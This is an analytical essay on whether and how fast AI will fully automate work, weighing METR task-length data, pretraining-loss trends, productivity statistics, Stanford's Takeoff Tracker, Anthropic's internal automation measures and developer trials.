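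METR's tests, mostly on software and research problems, show a steep decline. Mertens and colleagues found a gentle one in their grading study of thousands of job tasks. They fitted the equation

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta\log_{10}T$$

where *p* is the probability that the output is usable without edits and *T* is the time the task takes a person. Their estimate of β is −0.27. Starting from a 60% success rate, making a task ten times longer lowers success by about 6.6 percentage points. With the slope of −1.08 that they calculated from METR's data, success would fall from 60% to 34%.

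Mertens and colleagues looked for errors that might explain the difference. METR's tasks include some that take only seconds, but leaving out the shortest ones barely changed its slope. Workers may have misjudged how long tasks take, which would flatten the curve, but their estimates would typically have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. The researchers think it is more likely that the tasks themselves differ. A program either works or fails, whereas many office tasks have a range of acceptable answers.

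If the slope is steep, AI goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a given length within a short time, which the researchers call a "crashing wave". If the slope is gentle, success rises slowly at every length at once, like a tide. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60% to just over 70%. Their success rates on longer and shorter tasks rose at a similar pace.

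On these figures, task length isn't much of an obstacle, but reliability is a bigger one. The length of task that AI can do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, so AI would reach the same success rate on tasks a hundred times longer only 18 months later. The same estimates imply that, for tasks of any given length, the logit of the success rate rises by about 0.36 a year. Going from 70% to 99% success raises the logit by 3.75, which would take about ten years.

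Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030 for output that is just good enough to use, and near-perfect success at the level of an average worker by 2035. They regard this as a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow.

The study is good evidence against one kind of ceiling, in which AI does short tasks well and long ones very badly, but much weaker evidence against ceilings in general. The tasks that the researchers screened out at the start may be the hardest to automate. They also gave the models all the relevant information in a single prompt, so the tasks didn't involve searching through files, using software or asking a client follow-up questions. Those steps account for much of the difficulty of a long project.

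Difficulty also depends on more than length. Legal tasks had the lowest success rate of any job family, 49.8%, but that rate showed no clear relationship with task length. An average success rate of 70% could mean that AI fails 30% of the time at every task, or that it always fails at 30% of tasks and never at the rest. Better reliability could raise the rate to 100% in the first case, but in the second the rate may already be at its ceiling. The projections assume that AI will eventually succeed at every task, because they use a logistic curve with no ceiling below 100%.

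Measurements by length are also least reliable for the hardest tasks. METR estimates a task's length from the times of people who completed it, and uses a rougher guess where nobody did. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the results to account for the uncertainty in those times. The rate at which AI's time horizon doubles changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times longer or shorter. It remains untested whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could make the doubling time wrong as well.

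### Whether the pace will hold

To estimate the time to full automation, we would need to know how fast machines will improve, even if we knew exactly how hard the remaining tasks were. In November 2026, OpenAI released some unusual evidence on this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), which gives the pretraining loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how poorly it predicts text it hasn't seen.

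In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's loss figures for METR. OpenAI had measured the loss of 13 models on the same set of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. The METR team fitted two straight lines to the figures, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast.

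This doesn't mean that AI is getting through the remaining tasks seven times as fast, because AI became far more useful during years when loss barely moved. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training, including the methods that teach models to reason before they answer. The later acceleration in loss is large partly because loss had improved so little before it.

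Other evidence also suggests that loss captures only part of capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared publicly downloadable models that had the same loss but different release dates. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, still rose over time, about half as fast as those of the best downloadable models.

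The index also has no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers have hypothesized that models differ in how well they use a longer output, which could explain the mismatch.

Another possible explanation for the steep fall in loss is a one-off catch-up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Averaging over the whole period since 2022 roughly allows for this and gives a fall of between 0.04 and 0.05 a year, about twice the old pace but less than a third of the recent one.

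The measurements may also be imperfect. OpenAI has acknowledged that its test set is small, and Mowshowitz mentions a change in how the models split text into pieces, which might affect comparisons with the oldest models. He also reports Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact, but doubts that an artefact explains the result. The models since GPT-5.3 have improved so much that some real acceleration seems likely, though how long it will last is much less clear.

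Progress on broader measures of AI capability has sped up before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four such measures and tested how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the report attributes to reasoning models.

But an acceleration may not keep growing. An entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), written after METR's study of Anthropic, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each had a single speed-up of about twofold, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. If Anthropic's speed-up came from adopting the same training methods later than OpenAI, it would be weak evidence that AI is now accelerating its own development.

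Faster progress would not remove the uncertainty about the ceiling either. In the example with two curves, doubling the pace after year 1 would bring both to their year-5 values of 95% and 78% automation by year 3. Nobody would know in advance which of the two the field would reach.

### Evidence that could settle the question

Counting automated tasks every year will reveal a ceiling on automation only when automation gets close to it. Epoch AI's method of testing curves on unseen data has the same weakness, because no data yet exist for the hardest tasks.

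Researchers could learn more, sooner, from the tasks that AI still fails. They would draw a random sample of all the work in a field, including tasks that look hopeless for AI, and have new models attempt the same sample every few months. They should record how many hours of human help each task still needs, not only whether the model succeeds. If AI masters tasks in order of difficulty, its success rate on the hardest fifth stays at zero until the automated share reaches 80%, whether or not a ceiling exists. A ceiling would become less likely if the hours of help fell steadily even for the hardest tasks, and more likely if they stayed flat through several generations of models that improved at everything else.

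The pace is easier to check. If OpenAI was catching up, its loss should fall more slowly again once it has used up the backlog of research, perhaps during 2027, whereas if the change is lasting, loss should keep falling by around 0.15 a year. Kaplan has also published Anthropic's loss curve, and testing several companies' models on the same text would show whether the acceleration goes beyond OpenAI.

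## Can productivity statistics show an acceleration in time?

US labour productivity is growing faster than before the pandemic. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, reviewed the figures in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, an August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. Output per hour rose by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has risen by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. If the faster pace lasted a decade, GDP per person would be 7% higher than otherwise. That is a substantial gain, but the current pace only matches the average since 1947 and is slower than the nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004.

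### Whether AI is behind the faster growth

Syverson doubts that AI alone started the rise, which began a few months before the release of ChatGPT, when investment in AI was still tiny compared with the economy. During the pandemic, Americans changed jobs and founded companies at unusually high rates, and the timing of that burst fits the rise better. But AI could be contributing by now, since spending on data centres had become obvious in the national investment figures by 2025. Syverson thinks AI becomes a more plausible cause the longer the faster growth lasts.

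If AI is responsible for the acceleration, productivity growth should have risen most in the sectors that use AI most. To check this, Syverson multiplied each sector's productivity growth by its share of hours worked, which gives its contribution to national growth. He then compared the change in that contribution between 2007–19 and 2019–25 with the share of the sector's firms that told a 2025 Census Bureau survey that they used AI. Contributions tended to rise more in sectors where more firms used AI, but the link was weak enough to be due to chance.

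Retail has a large influence on that result. It sped up a lot while using little AI, and without it the correlation more than doubles and is less likely to be a coincidence. Syverson warns that ignoring retail is statistically risky. Retail also shows that a large sector can speed up for reasons unrelated to AI, and those reasons may have affected other sectors too. The later period starts three years before ChatGPT, so it includes growth that today's AI tools could not have caused.

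Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. A small set of industries accounts for most of the productivity gains since late 2022. Industries that use more AI have grown faster, but AI adoption explains little of the change in each industry's contribution to the total.

Even if AI is raising productivity, the gains may not come from the kind of AI that forecasters have in mind. According to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, on the blog geekway, the economist Daniel Rock believes that today's statistics reflect the machine learning of the 2010s and that generative AI is still too new to show up in them.

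### The 2025 figures and later revisions

Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that the productivity take-off had become visible. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports his estimate that productivity grew by roughly 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. The government had just cut its count of jobs added that year from 584,000 to 181,000, while GDP seemed to be growing at an annual rate of 3.7% in the fourth quarter. Brynjolfsson concluded that companies were starting to "harvest" their earlier investments in AI, but he wanted to see several more periods of growth to confirm the trend.

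The official figures turned out lower. The March edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported growth of 2.2% for 2025, which the bureau has since raised to 2.3%. Brynjolfsson may have measured growth from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, which the bureau first put at 2.8% and now puts at 2.4%. On either measure, productivity grew more slowly in 2025 than in 2024.

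The quarterly figures have changed much more. This table compares earlier and later official estimates, with quarterly growth at annual rates.

| Period | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | 4.9% |

Between March and November 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of productivity growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 by more than half. On 8 December, five weeks after first publishing its estimate for the third quarter of 2026, it raised that estimate to 4.9%, the highest since 2020. The revision also raised estimated growth over the latest year from 2.1% to 2.4%.

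Some economists have changed their minds based on figures that later fell. Imas recounts in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that Jason Furman, previously a sceptic, came to agree with Brynjolfsson in March, citing both studies of individual businesses and the new national data. Productivity growth over the latest year was then 2.8%, but the figure is now 2.4%.

Brynjolfsson has also bet the economist Robert Gordon that productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year from 2020 to 2029. It has averaged 2.3% since the end of 2019, so Gordon will win only if growth averages less than about 0.8% for the rest of the decade ((10 × 1.8 − 6.75 × 2.3)/3.25). The threshold is below the postwar average, so a win for Brynjolfsson would provide little evidence about full automation.

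### How long detection takes

Suppose that annual growth varies around its trend with a standard deviation of *s* percentage points, and that the trend then rises by δ points. The average over *T* years has a standard error of *s*/√*T*. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, that average must exceed the old trend by 1.645 standard errors. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true rise must be larger by another 0.842 standard errors, which makes 2.49 in total. Solving for *T* gives

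$$T \approx \left(\frac{2.49\,s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

The answer depends heavily on *s*. *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, a 2006 study by Kahn and Rich for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, puts the standard deviation of quarterly growth since 1947 at nearly 4 points. If quarters are independent, averaging four of them halves this to about 2 points for a yearly average. Over the 11 quarters since the start of 2024, the standard deviation is only 1.6 points, or 0.8 for a yearly average, but that period contains no recession. The table also includes a value between 0.8 and 2.

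| Rise in annual growth | Comparable case | Years to detect, *s* = 0.8 | *s* = 1.2 | *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 points | Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on TFP | 810 | 1,820 | 5,060 |
| 0.7 points | The rise since mid-2022 | 8 | 18 | 51 |
| 1.6 points | The acceleration of the 1990s | 1.6 | 3.5 | 9.7 |
| 2.2 points | Jones and Tonetti's fast forecast | 0.8 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| 5 points | Low end of some AI boosters' claims | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

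The statistics can therefore show a very large acceleration within about a year, but a modest one could take decades to confirm. The rise since mid-2022 is only about four years old. If a true rise of 0.7 points had occurred then, a test today would detect it 54% of the time at the lowest noise level and 17% of the time at the highest, so failing to find a significant rise is weak evidence that none has happened. Aghion and Bunel's median estimate of AI's effect is almost the same size, at 0.68 points a year, so AI could be having the effect they predicted without a test detecting it.

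These waiting times are probably too short, because the formula treats the old trend as known exactly. If an economist estimates the old trend from the 12 years of the previous business cycle, the eight-year wait for a 0.7-point rise becomes about 25 years. At the highest noise level, no amount of new data would be enough. The formula also assumes that years are independent, which could make the waiting times too short or too long. Recessions and recoveries can affect several years in a row, which makes a change in trend harder to see, while some measurement errors reverse the following year and cancel out.

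A rise in growth that keeps getting larger is easier to detect than a single step. In the earlier example where AI output triples every year, AI adds about 2 points to growth in the first year and 7 in the second. The second year would stand out even at the highest noise level. AI output would still be about two years from equalling human output, though publication delays would use up some of that time. If growth speeds up only after most tasks have been automated, as convexity implies, there would be less warning.

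### The acceleration of the 1990s

US productivity growth roughly doubled in the mid-1990s, from about 1.5% a year to about 3%, and economists argued for years about whether the change was real. In 2000, Gordon attributed about half of it to the business cycle and much of the rest to the computer industry alone. The slowdown of 1973 had taken even longer to recognise. Policymakers went on overestimating how fast the economy could grow, and many economists think this contributed to the double-digit inflation that followed.

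Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, found that productivity data alone could not establish that the trend had risen in the 1990s, even after allowing for the business cycle. They therefore added data on consumption and workers' pay, both adjusted for inflation and divided by hours worked. Growth theory predicts that these follow the same long-run trend as productivity, and much of their noise is different. Their model assumes that the trend switches between a fast and a slow regime, and estimates the probability of being in each. In the 2006 version, growth is 2.9% in the fast regime and 1.3% in the slow one.

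To test the model, Kahn and Rich gave it only the data available in August of each year. The estimated probability of fast growth rose noticeably in the 1998 data. By 1999, about two years after the switch, which they date to 1997, it was almost as high as the estimate made with hindsight. With productivity data alone, the formula above gives between 1.6 and 9.7 years for a rise of that size. The extra series appear to have made a large difference, although Kahn and Rich designed the model already knowing what had happened in the 1990s.

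The next change in trend was a harder test, because nobody yet knew the outcome. In mid-2005 the model began to signal a return to slow growth, because pay was rising slowly. The government then revised its pay data upwards, the signal faded, and in November 2006 Kahn and Rich reported that the trend remained strong. But the Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) dates the slowdown to 2005, so the first signal was right and better data temporarily hid it. The Cleveland Fed says the model still detected the change within about two years. In 2025 the model gave a 41% probability that the economy was back in the fast regime.

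This method could miss an acceleration caused by automation. It assumes that pay rises in line with productivity, so it treats slow pay growth as a sign of a slow productivity trend, but automation can raise output while reducing the share that workers receive. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose by 2.4% but hourly pay, after inflation, by only 0.7%. Labour's share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947.

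### The productivity J-curve

Productivity statistics can be biased as well as noisy. Companies that adopt a major new technology have to retrain staff, redesign processes and reorganise departments. This work is an investment, but statisticians usually don't count its results as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and later grows faster than actual productivity, a pattern Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call the productivity J-curve.

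For example, suppose 100 employees produce 100 units an hour, and their company assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI. Measured output falls to 95 units, although the five are producing something valuable. When the redesign is finished, the five return to production and the 100 employees make 110 units an hour. Measured productivity rises 16% from its low point, but the true gain is 10%. TFP has a second error, because the new way of working is a form of capital that the statistics leave out of inputs, so all of the later gain appears as greater efficiency.

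New technologies can take decades to raise measured productivity growth. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* reports that in the US this took nearly 50 years for steam power and about 25 years for electric motors, combustion engines and computers. Syverson says that for some earlier technologies the statistics may have understated productivity for well over a decade, by a total of more than 10%. For software and computer hardware, he and his colleagues estimated that TFP was 15.9% higher than the official figures.

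The J-curve is a good reason not to treat slow growth as proof that AI has no effect. But it can also fit almost any result, since slow growth could mean that companies are still investing and fast growth could mean that they have begun to benefit from those investments. Testing it requires a separate measure of the hidden investment. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson inferred it from stock-market values, which is risky during an AI boom because optimism alone can raise share prices.

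The J-curve can also hide a small acceleration much more easily than a large one. A steady amount of hidden investment lowers measured output without slowing its growth. To hide 5 points of extra growth, hidden investment would have to rise by about 5% of output every year, reaching 14% of output after three years. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated hidden investment in AI at 0.55% of output in 2017. That investment has surely grown since, but it could not hide explosive growth for long.

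### Stanford's Takeoff Tracker

Instead of relying on productivity alone, economists can look for other signs of an economy that runs mainly on machines. In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus proposed six signs of an approaching "economic singularity", in which better computing makes growth speed up without limit:

- firms can easily substitute capital for labour;
- productivity growth is rising;
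- capital's share of income is rising;
- the amount of capital per unit of output is rising, perhaps ever faster;
- computers and software make up a growing share of capital;
- more productivity growth is escaping the official accounts.

Nordhaus concluded at the time that the singularity was not near. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* extends these tests in its Takeoff Tracker, a monthly set of 12 indicators that Brynjolfsson and Trammell work on. The tracker uses the second, third and fifth signs. It leaves out substitution and unrecorded growth because they are hard to measure regularly, and capital per unit of output because it is unclear whether to expect a rise or a fall. Companies may build up machines before output responds, but in a fully automated economy each machine should eventually produce more.

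The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) gave these readings in June:

| Evidence of takeoff | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild | Computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research capital; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, TFP, labour productivity and energy use; real interest rates; capital's share of spending on electronics, counting the whole supply chain; the highest such share in any industry |

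The lab saw no decisive evidence of takeoff overall. All four indicators of growth in output, productivity or total energy use were neutral. The indicators that showed mild evidence mostly measure inputs to AI, such as chips and electricity, rather than outputs. Computing equipment's share of all equipment had only returned to its early-2000s level, and no takeoff followed then.

To produce a reading, the lab fits a straight-line trend to an indicator, usually using data from 1997 to 2019, and simulates the later values that ordinary fluctuations might produce. It then compares the latest year's average with the simulations. A result at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of takeoff, one between the 80th and the 95th as mild evidence, and one at or below the 20th as evidence against it.

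### Testing the tracker

With 12 indicators, some false alarms are likely. If nothing had changed and the indicators were independent, at least one would give a strong reading 46% of the time (1 − 0.95¹²), and two or more would 12% of the time. At least one would give a mild or strong reading 93% of the time, but five or more, as in June, would only 7% of the time.

In reality the indicators overlap. Software appears in two of them, and electricity is part of total energy use. A single chance event can affect several indicators at once, so clusters of high readings are more common than these figures suggest. The monthly updates also add opportunities for a false alarm.

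However, the two strong readings probably didn't arise by chance. The simulations hold each indicator at its trend value for 2010 instead of extending the old trend to the present, so an indicator that keeps rising at its old pace will eventually count as strong evidence. Suppose the logit of some share has risen by 0.02 a year since 1997, with random variation of 0.1 around the trend. The 95th percentile is then about 0.16 above the 2010 value. The logit would reach that level in 2018, before modern AI could have affected it, and by 2026 it would be almost twice as far above the 2010 value.

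The lab chose this rule so that the continuation of a trend would count as evidence. This is reasonable if the question is how far the economy has moved towards relying on capital, since older kinds of automation also contribute to that. It is less useful for finding out whether AI has changed the pace, because the lab describes both strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trends. A second reading for each indicator, measured against the extended trend, would distinguish a new acceleration from an old trend.

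The growth indicators have the opposite weakness and can easily miss a modest acceleration. At the two higher noise levels in the detection table, a single year's growth must be about 2 to 3.3 points above the 2010 trend to count as strong evidence. A lasting rise of 0.7 points would reach that threshold in only 10% to 14% of years, while a rise of 5 points would reach it in at least 80%. The neutral readings in June are therefore good evidence that explosive growth had not begun, but AI could already have been adding a few tenths of a point to growth.

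## Do measures of AI's share of work track real automation?

National statistics could take years to show a modest acceleration, so people who forecast that full automation is near mostly rely on more direct measures of the work AI does or can do. One measure relevant to the full automation of AI research is Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. For the full automation of remote work, a relevant measure is the best AI agent's score on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of freelance projects, which rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year.

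### Claude's share of Anthropic's work

The 26% comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September. Anthropic had its own models rate the work, and work that Claude led could still have a human supervisor.

An AI rater might credit Claude with work that a person led, but the February figure limits how often this can have happened. If the rater had made this mistake on more than 1% of human-led work, the February figure would have been above 1% even if Claude had led nothing. An error rate of 1% would add less than one percentage point to the August figure. The rater could distort the August figure more by missing work that Claude led. If it missed a third of that work, the true share in August was 39%.

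It would be a bigger problem if the rater's errors changed between the two months. Agents were working far more hours by August, and a model might rate them as leading the work just because they were more active. Anthropic could check for this by having people rate a random sample of work from both months.

If the February share was exactly 1%, a straight line on the logit scale has Claude leading half of the work in October 2026, 79% in December and 95% in March 2027. If the share was 0.1%, the line reaches 95% in December 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, whose extrapolation of Anthropic's data gives later dates, with Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. A December figure well below 79% would count against the straight line.

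Other measures of AI's share at the same company are much higher. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, an October securities filing put Claude's share of code contributions at over 90%. The last column of the table shows the uplift that the formula 1/(1 − *f*) would give if each measure were the automated share, *f*.

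| Measure | AI's share | Implied uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development led by Claude, August | 26% | 1.35 |
| Agents' hours as a share of all hours, August | 86% | 7 |
| Code contributions written by Claude, September | Over 90% | Over 10 |

None of the three measures equals the automated share of work. Agents' hours probably overstate it, because an employee can run several agents at once and discard most of their output. The share of work that Claude led probably understates it, because Claude may do most of the tasks in a project that a person leads.

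### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety developed the index with Scale Labs. The index contains 240 real projects from 358 verified freelancers, worth an average of $600 each, according to The Decoder. Evaluators compare the AI's result for each project with a paid professional's. The score is the share of projects on which they rate the AI's result at least as good.

The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

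On the logit scale, 2.5% is −3.66 and 41.3% is −0.35, a rise of 3.31 in 13 months. Reaching 95% takes another 3.30, so a straight line would get there about 13 months later, in December 2027. The date changes a lot with the choice of points:

| Points on the line | Months from November 2026 to 95% |
|---|---|
| 15.8% in July 2026, 41.3% in November | 10 |
| 2.5% in October 2025, 41.3% in November | 13 |
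| 2.5% in October 2025, 21% in November | 24 |

The 21% in the last row is roughly what Anthropic reported for two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A forecast from the best score therefore depends on a single model that did about twice as well as its closest rivals. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety also gave the models stronger scaffolding than in earlier tests. Scaffolding is the software that lets a model use tools and work through a project in steps, and this change may explain some of the rise since 2025.

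The starting score of 2.5% is also imprecise, because it represents only six successes in 240 projects. The agent's underlying success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.2% to 5.4%, which puts the time to reach 95% between 10 and 17 months.

A more basic problem is that the score measures how often evaluators judge AI's work at least as good as the professional's, which is different from the share of projects AI can do. If a second, equally skilled freelancer redid every project, evaluators would probably prefer the original about half the time, so the second freelancer might score around 50%, or more if many results tied. By that standard, 41.3% may be fairly close to human level, while 95% would require AI to match or beat the professional on nearly every project. Having other freelancers redo a sample of the projects would show what score to expect from a person.

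The result was less impressive when Epoch AI had six models, including Fable 5.2, attempt tasks from its own staff's work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of the models met the organisation's standard for employees. The 240 freelance projects are also not a random sample of remote work, and the roughly 140 that Fable 5.2 failed are probably the harder ones.

### Why a share of code is not a share of work

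Anthropic's filing also states that engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Under Amdahl's law, engineers who used to spend half their time coding could finish at most twice as many projects, so they would need at most twice as much code. For code output to rise 45-fold, coding must once have taken up 98% of their time (1 − 1/45). A reader made a similar point about a post in which Kwa tried to infer researchers' uplift from an earlier eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output.

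Coding surely didn't take up 98% of their time, so either AI has sped up the other work too, or engineers now produce code they would not have bothered with before. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that AI could write 90% of a company's code and still make its engineers less than twice as productive, because low-value code becomes so easy to produce. For example, a team might build prototypes of many more ideas without coming up with good ideas any more often.

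If extra code can partly replace other work, the gain is larger. For example, if research output is proportional to the square root of the amount of code, and other work is unchanged, 45 times as much code would multiply output by 6.7. The same increase in code could therefore mean an uplift of 2 or of nearly 7, depending on how far code can replace other work, which nobody has measured.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) allows a more direct comparison. It followed 802 developers at another company, a software firm, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before merging.

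By April 2026 the number had roughly doubled, and the firm was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The formula predicts ten times as many pull requests if AI does 90% of the work, while a doubling corresponds to an automated share of 50%. People at the firm were still deciding what to build, directing the AI and checking the results, which a share of code doesn't measure.

AI may not have caused all of the doubling. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% at first, then kept rising as developers used the tools more. Under the strictest controls, it reached 1.5 times the earlier level, which corresponds to an automated share of 33%. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of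 the effect is uncertain.

A public target gives people a reason to inflate the number, for instance by splitting one change into several. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since the added pull requests were larger than before. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. Conditions at the firm were unusually favourable for AI, with no limits on how much developers could use, and He and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound for the industry. Even there, AI brought almost no gain in old codebases. The gain also didn't clearly speed up after any of three major model releases, although the firm's logs don't record which model each developer was using.

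### Work that moves to review

Suppose a pull request takes three hours to write and one hour to review. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, the total falls from four hours to two, an uplift of 2. A study that timed only the writing would report an uplift of 3. Reviewing would grow from a quarter of the team's working time to half.

At the firm that He and colleagues studied, each reviewer came to handle about twice as many pull requests. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. If they were skipping checks that mattered, the doubling overstates the gain. Reassuringly, developers didn't have to undo or repair merged changes more often than before, although some defects take years to appear.

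AI now does part of the reviewing at other companies too. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of surveyed developers had used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and between 13% and 23% let it write review comments on its own. Interviews suggested that a growing number of pull requests pushes developers to use AI for review. At Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

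Review is one of several stages between writing code and finishing a product. In a 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match (as described by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). Applying Kwa's formula in reverse to these increases implies an automated share of up to 64% for coding and 23% for releases.

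Releases may understate the gain if each one now contains more. Downloads are a worse measure of what programmers produce, because they also depend on how much software people want. In AI research the finished product is a better model, and METR's central estimate is that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as before, a much smaller increase than the 45-fold increase in code. But by Cotra's calculation, doubling the pace could still require an uplift of about 10, so the smaller increase doesn't show that Claude's share of the work is small.

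### Trials that take AI away

A randomised trial avoids many of these problems. METR ran one in 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers working on code they knew well. The developers estimated how long each task would take without AI, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. They took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer), though Fortune reports that they had expected it to speed them up. The AI tools they used are now almost two years old, so the trial is now mainly useful as evidence that people can misjudge AI's effect on their own work.

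METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial were 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and new recruits were 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). These central estimates correspond to uplifts of 1.22 (1/0.82) and 1.04.

METR (2026) considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers were no longer willing to work without AI. Some declined to join, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part. The time spent on each task was also hard to measure when developers ran several agents at once, because they weren't working on only one task.

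Withholding tasks can greatly bias a trial's results. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, saving 25% of the time overall. If the developer withholds four fifths of the tasks that AI speeds up, only one in six of the tasks left in the trial benefits from AI, and the measured saving is 8%. The bias also grows as AI improves, because people become less willing to work without it. A series of such trials could therefore show a flat trend while the real saving was increasing.

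### Asking the people who use it

Surveys cost less than trials and don't require anyone to stop using AI. Anthropic used a staff survey as evidence in its February 2026 risk report. In its review of that report, METR (2026) recommended a larger sample, different framing and more precise answer options, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative answer, which matters in a small survey.

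By August, Anthropic was making the broader claim that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

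METR's later estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so the gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial. But readers of the public statement could not have known that the company was so close to the threshold of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

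Outside observers have little to check such statements against. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that existing data, mainly benchmarks, may not reflect real-world automation, and proposes metrics for tracking it.

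### Measuring shares and output together

No study measures both AI's share of the tasks and the human hours saved on the same projects. Kwa's suggestion of comparing older AI models with newer ones is a good starting point, because nobody would have to work without AI. A company could randomly assign whole projects to teams with its newest model or teams with a model from a year earlier. It would have to choose the projects before assigning them, so that nobody could hold any back.

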